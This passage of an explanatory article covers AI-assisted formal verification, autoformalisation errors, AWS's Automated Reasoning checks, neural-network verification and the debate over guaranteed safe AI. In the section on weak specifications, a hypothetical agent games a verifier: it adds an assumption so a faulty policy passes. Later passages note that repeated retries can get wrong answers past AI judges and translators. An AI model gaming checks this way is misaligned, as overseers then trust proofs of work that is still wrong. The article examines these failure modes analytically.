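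The guarantee is also limited to single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, running in a modelled Linux environment. It applies only to the RISC-V version of each program. A compiler may translate the same source code differently for the processors in most laptops and phones, especially where the C standard leaves the result undefined.

Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications of some that Claude could not prove. It has invited others to check them. The 239 proofs are the successes from a larger number of attempts, so they do not give a success rate on their own.

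*Pre-QED* raises a more basic objection, which is that a fuzz harness covers only one way of using a library. Suppose a library can parse, edit, print and delete documents:

```
fuzz harness:           parse the input, then delete the document
verification harness:   make any legal sequence of calls to
                        parse, edit, print and delete
```

A proof based on a fuzz harness that never prints anything will still succeed if a library's print function writes past the end of a buffer. *Pre-QED* contributes verification harnesses that model all legal uses of 29 libraries, and publishes them as challenges for others to prove.

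Proofs about a library should be much harder because they have to cover any number of calls in any order, which requires an invariant that the library's data satisfies between calls. Someone also has to define which calls are legal, as Microsoft had to when it modelled how Windows calls a driver.

### Proof assistants and solvers

In Rocq and Lean, the author has to supply the reasoning that Z3 would search for automatically. This used to be a serious disadvantage. According to the Dafny paper, the proofs for CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, are eight times as long as the compiler.

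Language models make long proofs much less of an obstacle. РБК-Україна reports that the proofs in the fuzz-test project total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 in a typical proof. By comparison, the specification and proof of AWS's whole authorization engine came to 11,570 lines of Dafny. The comparison is rough because the AWS team proved properties of source code, while Claude had to reason about individual machine instructions.

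| | SMT solver, as in Dafny | Proof assistant, as in Rocq or Lean |
|---|---|---|
| What the language model writes | Invariants and hints | The whole proof, with some help from automation |
| What finds the missing steps | The solver's search | The language model, by trial and error |
| What users must trust | The translation into formulas and a large solver, unless it writes certificates | A small kernel and the definitions in the theorem |
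| What a failed attempt reveals | Often a counterexample, sometimes only a timeout | The step that failed, but not whether the property is false |
| Main risk after a change | The search may fail on an unrelated proof | The author may have to rewrite much of a long proof |

The small kernel matters most when nobody can read the proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean checked the code and declared "full confidence" in it. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others. Z3 would be far harder to duplicate because it is so large.

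Clark Barrett, a solver expert who helped write the SMT-LIB standard, has co-founded a company that plans to verify software in Lean, according to Metz in *Cyber Defence*.

An SMT solver is still the better tool for something like a CEL rule. Z3 needs no written proof, and it can return a counterexample, such as a port number, that a developer understands immediately. A language model working in Rocq would first have to discover that the rule is false, and failing to prove the rule would not show that. Proof assistants are more attractive for important code that changes slowly, when engineers can wait weeks for automated work and want a record that others can check.

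### How much people still have to read

A proof assistant checks the proof, but a reader still has to check the theorem and the definitions it depends on. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents verified xv6, a small operating system kernel used in teaching, and wrote 1,266,274 lines of Rocq. The main theorem depends on 795 definitions totaling 6,660 lines, about one line for every 190 the agents wrote. A reviewer also has to trust the formal description of the RISC-V processor and some outside libraries.

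Google DeepMind used Lean to verify the cryptographic core of Signal, a messaging app whose protocol WhatsApp also uses. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that researchers wrote the specifications with AI models and that human experts reviewed every one. The proofs took four weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines of reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million lines proving that the compiled program matches the protocol. The program was compiled for Arm processors, which most phones use.

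Agents then flagged about 1% of the code for people to review. If that means 1% of all the Lean code, it comes to about 65,000 lines, more than five times the length of the AWS specification and proof. Reviewing that much formal logic carefully is a large job.

### Specifications that are too weak or wrong

The propose-and-check loop is only as good as its specification. Suppose an agent has to make Google's faulty admission policy pass, and may edit the invariant as well as the policy. It could leave the policy alone and add one assumption:

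```
assume:   the user has no approval and is not an administrator
assume:   the program does not run in production
assert:   the answer is no
```

The verifier would now accept the policy because the faulty first line applies only in production. The solver's reasoning would be correct, but unapproved users could still run privileged programs in production.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects measurements of how often language models write specifications that differ from what people meant. Tolmach and Klaus work at Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have an interest in showing that experts are still needed, but the measurements come from other researchers.

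In one of these studies, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the statements as well formed, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. About a third of the accepted statements therefore meant something different from the original mathematics, and proving them would have proved a different result.

A single wrong word in a translation can make a false statement provable. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from a 2026 paper by Cornish and colleagues, who gave language models deliberately false statements to translate. One was "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The correct value is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. One model translated the statement but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. An implication with an impossible assumption is always true, so the false statement became provable. Cornish and colleagues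 found such silent corrections in every specially trained translator they tested, most often in those that were best at translating true statements.

Language models make similar errors about software. In a study of Verus, they wrote specifications that left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. The SysMoBench team asked Claude to use the modelling language TLA+ to describe etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Etcd uses a published algorithm called Raft. Claude's description essentially reproduced the one in the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

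A description of ZooKeeper, another system for coordinating machines, had a subtler error. The real code stores one vote per server and overwrites it when the server changes its mind. The language model's version stored votes in a set, so old votes remained:

```
server A votes for 1, then changes its vote to 2

real code:           A -> 2
language model:      { A voted for 1,  A voted for 2 }
```

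A proof about the second version might include a vote that A had withdrawn. Across the leading language models, these descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

Such errors do less harm in bug finding. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude formalise one of the company's software libraries, which led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Developers can confirm each bug in the real code, as they could with SAGE's crashing files. But if the formal version left out an error path, the exercise would miss any bugs there.

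### Checks on the specification

A solver can easily detect some weak specifications. To find an impossible assumption like 3ˣ = 5, a tool can give the solver the assumptions alone and check whether any values satisfy them all. If none do, any proof that relies on those assumptions is worthless. This check would not catch the extra assumption in the admission policy, which can be satisfied because many programs run outside production.

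Another query tests whether the specification allows two different results for the same input. This test would expose the weak contract for the largest element of an array, which accepts both 7 and 8 for [3, 7, 5]. However, many good specifications deliberately allow several results, and a specification that allows only one may still require the wrong result, such as the smallest element.

Engineers can also plant a known bug and check whether the specification rules it out. Google DeepMind put two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed back into an isolated copy of the code. According to ETV Bharat, the system produced a machine-checked proof that each faulty version was insecure. This is better evidence than a successful proof alone, because a trivial specification would have accepted the faulty code too. But two bugs are a small sample, and the test cannot reveal requirements that nobody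 thought of.

When a language model has written a formal description of existing code, Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the description and the code on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. AWS found errors this way even in a specification that experts had written. Tolmach and Klaus prefer to replace the language model with a conventional translator that follows a formal definition of the programming language. Engineers can then fix a faulty translation rule once for every program, whereas a language model may repeat the mistake.

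Asking a second language model to review the specification is less reliable. In the Verus study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. Unlike a proof checker, an AI judge can accept a wrong answer if an agent tries often enough, so its approval cannot replace a review by someone who knows what the software is for.

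## Checking answers in ordinary language

Unlike a program, a chatbot's answer is in English rather than a formal language, so the answer and the rules it should follow must be translated into formulas before a solver can check it. Researchers call this step autoformalisation, and companies now use language models for it. Since August 2025, AWS has sold Automated Reasoning checks as part of Amazon Bedrock, its platform for building applications on language models. The service checks answers to questions such as whether an employee qualifies for leave or a passenger for a refund.

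### From a staff handbook to a verdict

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes the steps. A company uploads a document, such as a staff handbook, and a language model turns it into a policy made of variables and rules. Each variable has a type, which can be true/false, a whole number, a decimal number or one value from a fixed list. It also has a description in English, which guides later translations. A policy on parental leave might look like this:

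```
fullTime    true/false      whether the employee works full-time
months      whole number    complete months of continuous employment
eligible    true/false      whether the employee may take parental leave

rule:   eligible  exactly when  fullTime and months >= 12
```

Someone who knows the subject should then review the policy. The service links each rule to the sentences that support it, and scores how accurately the policy represents the document and how much of the document it covers. The reviewer can also write test questions with the expected results. Long documents take a lot of work to review. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues), the technical paper behind the product, reports that a 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

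When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises (the facts of the case) and claims (the assertions in the answer). A solver then compares the three translations. By default, all three must agree, or the service reports that the translation is ambiguous.

The verdict then depends on two queries. Both contain the rules and the premises, but one adds the claim and the other adds its negation:

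| With the claim | With its negation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| sat | unsat | Valid: the claim follows from the rules |
| unsat | sat | Invalid: the claim contradicts the rules |
| sat | sat | Satisfiable: the rules leave the claim open |
| unsat | unsat | Impossible: the premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict one another |

Suppose an employee says that she has worked for the company for 14 months and asks whether she can take parental leave. The chatbot tells her that she qualifies. Neither of them mentions her hours. In SMT-LIB, the two queries are roughly:

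```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-logic ALL)
(declare-const fullTime Bool)
(declare-const months Int)
(declare-const eligible Bool)
(assert (= eligible (and fullTime (>= months 12))))
(assert (= months 14))
(push 1)
(assert eligible)
(check-sat)
; sat
(get-value (fullTime))
; ((fullTime true))
(pop 1)
(push 1)
(assert (not eligible))
(check-sat)
; sat
(get-value (fullTime))
; ((fullTime false))
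(pop 1)
```

The answer is right if she works full-time and wrong if she doesn't, so the verdict is "satisfiable". The service returns both cases. The company's application can then ask about her hours, or have the chatbot add "if you work full-time". With that condition among the premises, the second query becomes unsat and the answer is valid. The application has to act on the verdict itself, because the service reports problems but does not block answers, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*

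Small differences in a rule can change the verdict. AWS's own version of this rule makes full-time employees eligible after more than 12 months, but does not make everyone else ineligible. Under that rule, an answer telling a part-time employee that she qualifies would be "satisfiable" rather than "invalid". The rule would also leave open whether a full-time employee with exactly 12 months' service qualifies.

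A solver is most useful when several rules interact. An and colleagues give the example of a park where a senior's low-season ticket costs $35.75 after a discount, a processing fee and tax. A visitor with $35.40 asks whether she can get in, and a chatbot says no. However, the park also sells credits for 60 cents each that are worth a dollar towards the ticket. Using credits reduces the senior discount from 40% to 25%, but if she buys 15, she pays $35.34 in total. The solver found a way to pay with credits, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer correct. Those language models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

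### A correct proof of the wrong claim

Now suppose the employee does mention her hours, and says that she works full days on Mondays and Tuesdays. All three language models might take "full days" to mean full-time:

```
what she said:    14 months' service, two full days a week
premises:         months = 14, fullTime = true
claim:            eligible = true
verdict:          valid
```

The solver's reasoning is correct, because anyone with those values is eligible. But the proof is about a full-time employee, and she works two days a week. AWS's advice on writing descriptions could encourage this mistake, since it suggests setting the variable to true when users mention "working full hours". Comparing translations helps only if at least one of the language models gets the phrase right or makes a different mistake.

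A translation can also leave something out. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service might report that the claim is valid. It would probably list the fake note as untranslated, so an application should check that list before acting on the result.

AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) that its tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy". This is true of the solver, but AWS's documentation acknowledges that the translation from ordinary language may contain errors because language models produce it.

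### What the advertised 99% measures

AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). It repeated the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (June 2026). The closest figure in the technical paper, 99.4%, does not measure how many correct responses the service detects.

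An and colleagues based their test on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about documents in which many answers depend on conditions. The test had 377 correct answers and 186 that the service should not accept. The researchers made most of the 186 by altering correct answers mechanically, for example by deleting a necessary condition or changing "yes" to "no". They ran all 563 cases three times, using policies that nobody had reviewed:

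| | Accepted as valid | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 |

The service accepted 179 answers, of which 94.4% were right. It failed to accept 85.1% of the 1,131 correct answers. The paper's 99.4% "soundness" is the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a checker that accepted nothing would score 100%. The service's accuracy in the usual sense, the share of decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

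An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards a checker for not accepting answers, and they publish the other figures beside it. They chose it because customers wanted to know how likely a request was to receive a wrong approval. A rejected answer can still be useful, since the chatbot can revise it or pass the question to a person. But few readers of the advertisement would expect the service to fail to approve 85% of correct responses.

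The share of accepted answers that are right also depends on how often the chatbot is right. If the service accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the test, about 99% of accepted answers would be right for a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, and about 89% for one that was right half the time. The researchers also list as a limitation that real mistakes may be harder to detect than mechanical alterations.

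The researchers also tested language models as judges. When three judgements had to agree, the judges accepted 366 correct answers and 30 others, so 92.4% of the answers they accepted were correct. That is close to the service's 94.4%, and the judges accepted more than twice as many correct answers. The service therefore made fewer wrong approvals mostly because it accepted fewer answers. It also has the advantage of citing the rules that support each verdict, so a person can check the reasoning.

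Reviewing the policy can improve the results. In a small study of Ryanair's refund policy, the service initially accepted 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. After reviewers spent several hours revising the policy, the service accepted 20 of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. However, the reviewers had used some of the test questions during the revision, and 18 wrong answers are too few to show that the error rate is near zero.

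The revision also exposed a conflict between two rules, which led to the verdict "impossible". One rule denied refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and the other gave a refund to anyone the airline had refused to board. A person could see that the second rule was an exception to the first. Only the airline can settle another problem. The policy offers refunds for delays of at least five hours, but does not make clear whether passengers who still took the flight can claim one.

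The chatbot can also use the service's explanations to revise its answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of accepted answers from 9% to 46%. Some of the newly accepted answers may be wrong, because a chatbot that keeps revising may find wording that the translators misread. A small test of this risk comes from 14 benchmark questions that the documents could not answer. After up to ten rounds, the service had accepted an answer to one of these questions, a check that required three language-model judgements to agree had accepted answers to nine, and a single Claude Sonnet 3.7 judge had accepted answers to all 14.

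Checking one answer takes 5 to 15 seconds on average because several language models have to translate it. Zelkova doesn't need this translation and usually takes a fraction of a second.

### How often translation changes the meaning

Researchers outside Amazon have also measured translation errors. Most documents have no correct formal version to compare a translation with, so *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) compares two translations with each other. A language model translates a law into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. Z3 then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

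The researchers tested 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The formulas matched for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the language model and the area of law. Their repair method raised this to 79–95%. Exceptions, nested conditions and limits that depend on another quantity caused many of the remaining failures.

A later step can introduce the mismatch, so these figures are not error rates for the first translation. A match can also hide an error. If the first formula omits a condition, the English version will probably omit it too, and the second formula will match the first. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language model to compare the original rules with the English versions. The model flagged a change of meaning in about 16% of the rules whose formulas matched, though it is unreliable on legal text.

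Language models did better on technical requirements. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) translated 64 safety requirements for a kidney dialysis machine, and all 64 passed a round-trip check. Most of the requirements had a simple "if this, then that" form, and the researchers supplied a fixed list of 85 variables.

However, when they had a language model translate each requirement several times, 12 of the 64 produced formulas with different meanings. Their example is a temperature range from 33°C to 40°C:

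```
translation 1:    33 <  temperature <  40
translation 2:    33 <= temperature <= 40
translation 3:    33 <  temperature <= 40
```

Z3 can identify 33 and 40 as the temperatures on which the versions disagree. After a language model reworded the 12 requirements, their translations agreed. This shows that the new wording is clearer, but a person still has to check whether it matches what the machine's designers intended.

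Getting the expected verdict from the solver is weak evidence that a translation is right. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a paper with co-authors at AWS, examined 950 translations that the solver could process. For 260 of them, the solver gave the same verdict as it did for a reference formula with a different meaning. For instance, x > 5 and x < 5 mean different things, but both are satisfiable. A company that tests a policy only by the solver's verdicts could miss such errors.

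Singh and colleagues trained a language model to detect unfaithful translations. Given one faithful and one unfaithful translation, it would rank the faithful one higher about 96% of the time. Its scores can help a company decide which translations to review, but a high score doesn't prove that a translation is faithful.

Smaller language models take less time and computation, but they make more errors. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026), another paper with AWS authors, describes a small model trained to translate a set of logic problems into formulas. On the first attempt, the model produced a formula equivalent to the reference for only 44% of the problems. The leading language models may do much better on the same problems.

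### Rules, facts and judgements

All these studies assume that there is a rule or statement to translate. Whether one exists depends on the kind of claim the chatbot makes:

| Kind of claim | Example | What would serve as the specification | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows from written rules | "You qualify for leave" | The handbook, translated into formal rules | Often, with gaps and ambiguities |
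| States a fact about the world | "You have worked here for 14 months" | An accurate record of the relevant facts | For some narrow subjects, such as payroll |
| Makes a judgement | "This advice is helpful and harmless" | A precise definition that people accept | Only for small parts |

Claims about written rules suit a solver best. The rules already exist in a document, and its owner has the authority to settle ambiguities, as Ryanair could with the five-hour delay. Once a person has checked the formal version, the company can test thousands of answers against it.

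The facts a solver reasons from have to be checked elsewhere. In the leave example, the solver accepted the employee's statement that she had worked for 14 months. A payroll database could confirm it, but if the database were wrong, the solver could prove that she was eligible when she was not. The Azure network checks also depended on accurate records. For broader questions, such as what caused a war or whether a drug works, no database contains all the relevant facts. A solver can detect that two statements contradict each other, but consistent statements may both be false.

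Judgements are the hardest case. A company could add a true/false variable called `harmful` and a rule that the chatbot must not send harmful answers. The solver would apply the rule perfectly, but the result would depend entirely on how the language model had set the variable. A useful specification would have to define harm using features that the model can identify more reliably than harm itself.

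Harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty are difficult to define because the text of an answer often does not contain enough information to judge them. Instructions about which cleaning products produce toxic gas could protect one reader and help another to poison someone. Whether an answer is helpful depends on what the person wanted, which they may not have fully explained. Honesty depends partly on what the speaker believes, since people can say false things by mistake or deliberately mislead with true ones. People disagree about how to apply that idea to a language model.

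This is a more basic obstacle than translation errors. SAGE could count any crash as an error, and the translations from Rocq to Lean could be compared with the originals. Open-ended text has no comparable general standard for correctness. Even a perfect translator would not solve this problem, because nobody has written a definition of a correct answer for it to translate.

### Partial specifications

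One reply is that a specification can be useful without being complete. Microsoft's driver rules did not require a printer driver to print correctly, but they still exposed serious errors. In the same way, a company could check the precise parts of an answer and leave the rest to other methods.

*Prove What You Can* describes a method that checks individual steps of an argument and reuses only those that pass, so it does not need a complete translation of the problem. *VeriCoT* (2025) needs no policy written in advance. Its language model creates new variables when the existing ones cannot express a step, and marks the step as untranslatable if repeated attempts fail. Without an outside source of rules or facts, a logical check can show only that a conclusion follows from its premises, which may be false.

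A partial specification can also be deliberately strict. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, a paper from AWS, consider the rule that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated. A language model suggests several versions, and a solver arranges them by strength:

```
strictest:    certificates on both sides, and a signed payment token
weaker:       certificates on both sides
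weakest:      any valid credentials
```

If the company is unsure which version of the rule is intended, it can enforce one strict enough to guarantee the intended one. This may block some legitimate requests, but it will not allow a forbidden one. A customer who relies on the rule needs a version weak enough to be certain to hold whenever the rule does.

In 20 expert-judged cases, this method never selected a version that was too weak to enforce. Choosing the version that language models produced most often gave one that was too weak in 25% of cases. But the method's guarantee holds only if another language model correctly judges whether each version meets the intent. Among 152 further statements, the researchers confirmed three unsafe choices. They inspected only the cases that a language model had flagged, so there may be more.

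A hypothetical medical chatbot shows both the value and the limits of partial specifications. Suppose its owner adds a rule that it must never recommend more than 4,000 mg of a certain painkiller per day:

| The chatbot's advice | What the rule can establish |
|---|---|
| Two 500 mg tablets every four hours | 6,000 mg a day, so the advice breaks the rule |
| Two 500 mg tablets every eight hours | 3,000 mg a day, so the advice passes |
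| Two tablets whenever the pain returns | No daily total, so the rule gives no answer |
| Ignore the chest pain and rest | No dose, so the rule does not apply |

The rule prevents a dangerous overdose in the first case. In the third, the application could refuse to send advice about any dose it cannot calculate. But the second answer might be unsafe for a patient with liver disease, and the fourth might be the most dangerous. The owner can add rules for both, but cannot know when the list of rules is complete.

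The comparison with drivers is also imperfect because the Static Driver Verifier could identify every call to a Windows function from the code, whereas a language model has to recognise a dose in ordinary text and may miss a phrase such as "a couple of the strong ones". The owner could avoid this by having the chatbot enter the drug, dose and interval in a form. The solver would check these values, and the application would use the same values to generate the sentence the patient reads. This would also work for prices, dates and eligibility decisions, but not for advice that doesn't fit in a form.

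## Proofs about neural networks and their effects

If a proof could show that an AI model never gives a bad answer, nobody would need to check each answer. A trained neural network is a fixed calculation, so a tool can translate it into a formula much as it translates a program.

### A network as a formula

A neural network consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The weighted sums are linear constraints, which solvers handle with the simplex method. Each ReLU adds a choice between two cases, because its sum is either negative or not.

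Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use an example with one input x, two ReLUs and one output y, where y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They state that the output is always identical to the input. This script looks for an exception:

```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-logic ALL)
(declare-const x Real)
(define-fun relu ((t Real)) Real (ite (>= t 0.0) t 0.0))
(define-fun y () Real (+ (relu x) (relu (- x))))
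(assert (distinct y x))
(check-sat)
; sat
(get-value (x y))
; for example ((x (- 1.0)) (y 1.0))
```

A ReLU is "on" if its sum is at least 0 and "off" otherwise, which gives four cases:

```
first on,   second on       x = 0         y = 0      y equals x
first on,   second off      x > 0         y = x      y equals x
first off,  second on       x < 0         y = -x     y differs from x
first off,  second off      impossible
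```

The network therefore computes the absolute value of x, and the claim fails for every negative input. The claim holds for inputs between 0 and 1, the range that Katz and colleagues use in their example. If the script limits x to that range, the third case also becomes impossible and the solver returns unsat.

Each ReLU in a network is either active or inactive, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 ReLUs that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to try one by one. Katz and colleagues prove that checking linear properties of such networks is NP-complete, as is deciding whether a linear arithmetic formula without quantifiers can be satisfied.

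### Reluplex and aircraft avoidance

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, avoids most of these cases. It lets a ReLU's output disagree with its input for a while and repairs the disagreement later. Suppose it has to find an x between 0 and 1 for which y is at least 0.5. In slightly condensed form, it proceeds like this:

```
                    x      in1    out1    in2     out2    y
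start               0      0      0       0       0       0      y is too small
raise y             0      0      0.5     0       0       0.5    out1 does not match in1
raise in1 and x     0.5    0.5    0.5     -0.5    0       0.5    everything fits
```

In this example, Reluplex never had to consider the "on" and "off" cases separately. In the experiments, it split a ReLU into these two cases only after correcting it five times. After it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the limits it had derived often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

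The researchers tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system either reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict or advises a weak or strong turn left or right. It originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB. Its developers were exploring a replacement made of 45 neural networks, which together needed less than 3 MB. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft.

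Z3 and CVC4, both general-purpose solvers, solved none of eight simple queries about these networks when given four hours for each, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each. Katz and colleagues attribute the difference to the other solvers' exact arithmetic and lack of direct support for ReLUs. Reluplex used faster floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle make its answers wrong.

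Some of the results were:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit (low scores are better) | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 4.6 days |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never reports "clear of conflict" (one of two versions) | Proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours |
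| After a "weak left", with a large vertical separation, the network repeats that advice or reports "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested | 11 hours |

The last counterexample was a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining the network. But the 35 failures in the second row were acceptable, because the networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The property was too strict, and only someone who understood the system could recognise that error.

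### The state of the field in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three of the 13 competing tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The tools found 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. All three ran on graphics processors, which accounts for part of the improvement since 2017.

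The leading tools calculate limits on the units' values, layer by layer, and split the problem only if the limits are too loose. In the two-unit network, let a and b be the outputs of the ReLUs. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the aim is to prove that y never exceeds 1:

```
fixed limits:         a <= 1            b <= 1            y <= 2    no proof
   split, x >= 0:     a <= 1            b  = 0            y <= 1    proved
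   split, x <= 0:     a  = 0            b <= 1            y <= 1    proved
linear limits:        a <= (1 + x)/2    b <= (1 - x)/2    y <= 1    proved, no split
```

Because a and b both depend on x, they cannot both be large, but fixed limits do not capture this. Linear limits are written in terms of x, which cancels out when the tool adds them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear limits with splitting. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, has a conflict-driven core like Z3's.

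Two researchers at Stony Brook University created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. In the main track, the organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck, one from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, counting answers without a valid counterexample as wrong. This does not prove that Vibecheck is sound, since nobody knows the right answer to many of the problems. The organisers hope eventually to require proof certificates for unsat answers.

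The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on four sets of problems:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is consistent with a rule in a given region | 139 proved, 47 false |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to between one pixel and all of them do not change the label | 18 of 18 proved |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each colour value by at most 1/255 does not change the label | 123 of 200 proved |
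| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | All points in a box around several rewordings get the same label | 418 proved, 662 false |

A network's number of parameters (its adjustable numbers, mostly weights) is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, have less than a thousandth of VGGNet16's parameters, but 77 of the 200 problems about them went unsolved. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this set and left out cases that were easy to verify, so the share solved would probably be higher on ordinary images. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 as proved. However, the set contains few problems with known counterexamples, so results on it would not show whether a tool had wrongly declared properties proved.

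### Why size is only half the problem

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGGNet16 and about two million times as many as the transformers in the competition. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that SMT solvers and related methods so far work only on small networks. It forecasts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

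*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates guaranteed limits on attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier word, in the first two layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The main tests used five text samples. The limits hold for small changes around each sample, but they do not determine what GPT-2 will write.

Even a fast enough verifier would need a useful property to prove. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual form:

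```
for every input x' close to x:   the network's output for x' is not in the unsafe set S
```

Local robustness proofs suit images because a tiny change in brightness should not affect how a network labels a stop sign. Such a proof covers only images close to one particular image, and it does not establish that the label of that image was right.

Closeness is harder to define for text because a small edit, such as adding the word "not", can reverse the meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. In one workaround, used for the sentence classifiers in the competition, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks a box containing the lists for several rewordings. But the box may also contain points that correspond to no sentence, and the proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers.

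One could instead try to cover every possible text. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷ texts only ten pieces long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that can only submit texts and observe the outputs may have to try them all. A solver that examines the network's internal calculations can rule out many inputs at once, as Z3 does with firewall packets, but it still needs a precise description of the texts to cover.

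The other difficulty is defining the unsafe set S. For ACAS Xu, S can be "reports clear of conflict when an aircraft is directly ahead", which is defined by comparing five output scores. Nobody has a similar definition for a harmful answer written in ordinary language.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

A proof about ACAS Xu's advice also does not show that the system prevents collisions. For that, a verifier would need to combine the analysis of the advice with a model of how aircraft move when they follow it, which Katz and colleagues left for future work. The 2026 competition included a small problem of this type, about whether a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor drone stable. A small neural network trained to approximate the drone's physics represents its motion.

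Some researchers want to extend such proofs to powerful AI systems. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems were the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that combine a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, with a safety specification and a verifier.

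A hypothetical AI system that controls the gates of a reservoir shows how the parts fit together. All quantities are in centimetres of water level:

```
world model:      next level = level + inflow - release,   inflow <= 50 per hour
specification:    the level never exceeds 1000
to verify:        the AI system always releases at least  level - 950
```

If the level starts at or below 1000 and the AI system releases that much, the next level is at most level + 50 − (level − 950), which is 1000. The same argument applies every hour, so the reservoir never overflows. The verifier only has to prove the last line, a property of the AI system alone.

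### Objections and replies

Each part of this proof can fail in the real world. A storm might bring 80 centimetres of water in an hour, which would make the world model wrong. The specification does not cover the town downstream, which a sudden release could flood. If the level sensor is stuck at 700, the AI system will release too little water even though its calculation is correct.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the position paper's authors, calls the critiques by Zac Hatfield-Dodds and Andrew Dickson the two most substantive. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because someone must still show that the world model matches reality. He would rather study the possible threats directly. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, urges extreme scepticism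 towards claims that proofs will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. People already have strong reasons to want a proof that a drone cannot crash or that a DNA synthesis machine cannot make smallpox, yet today's machines come with no such proofs.

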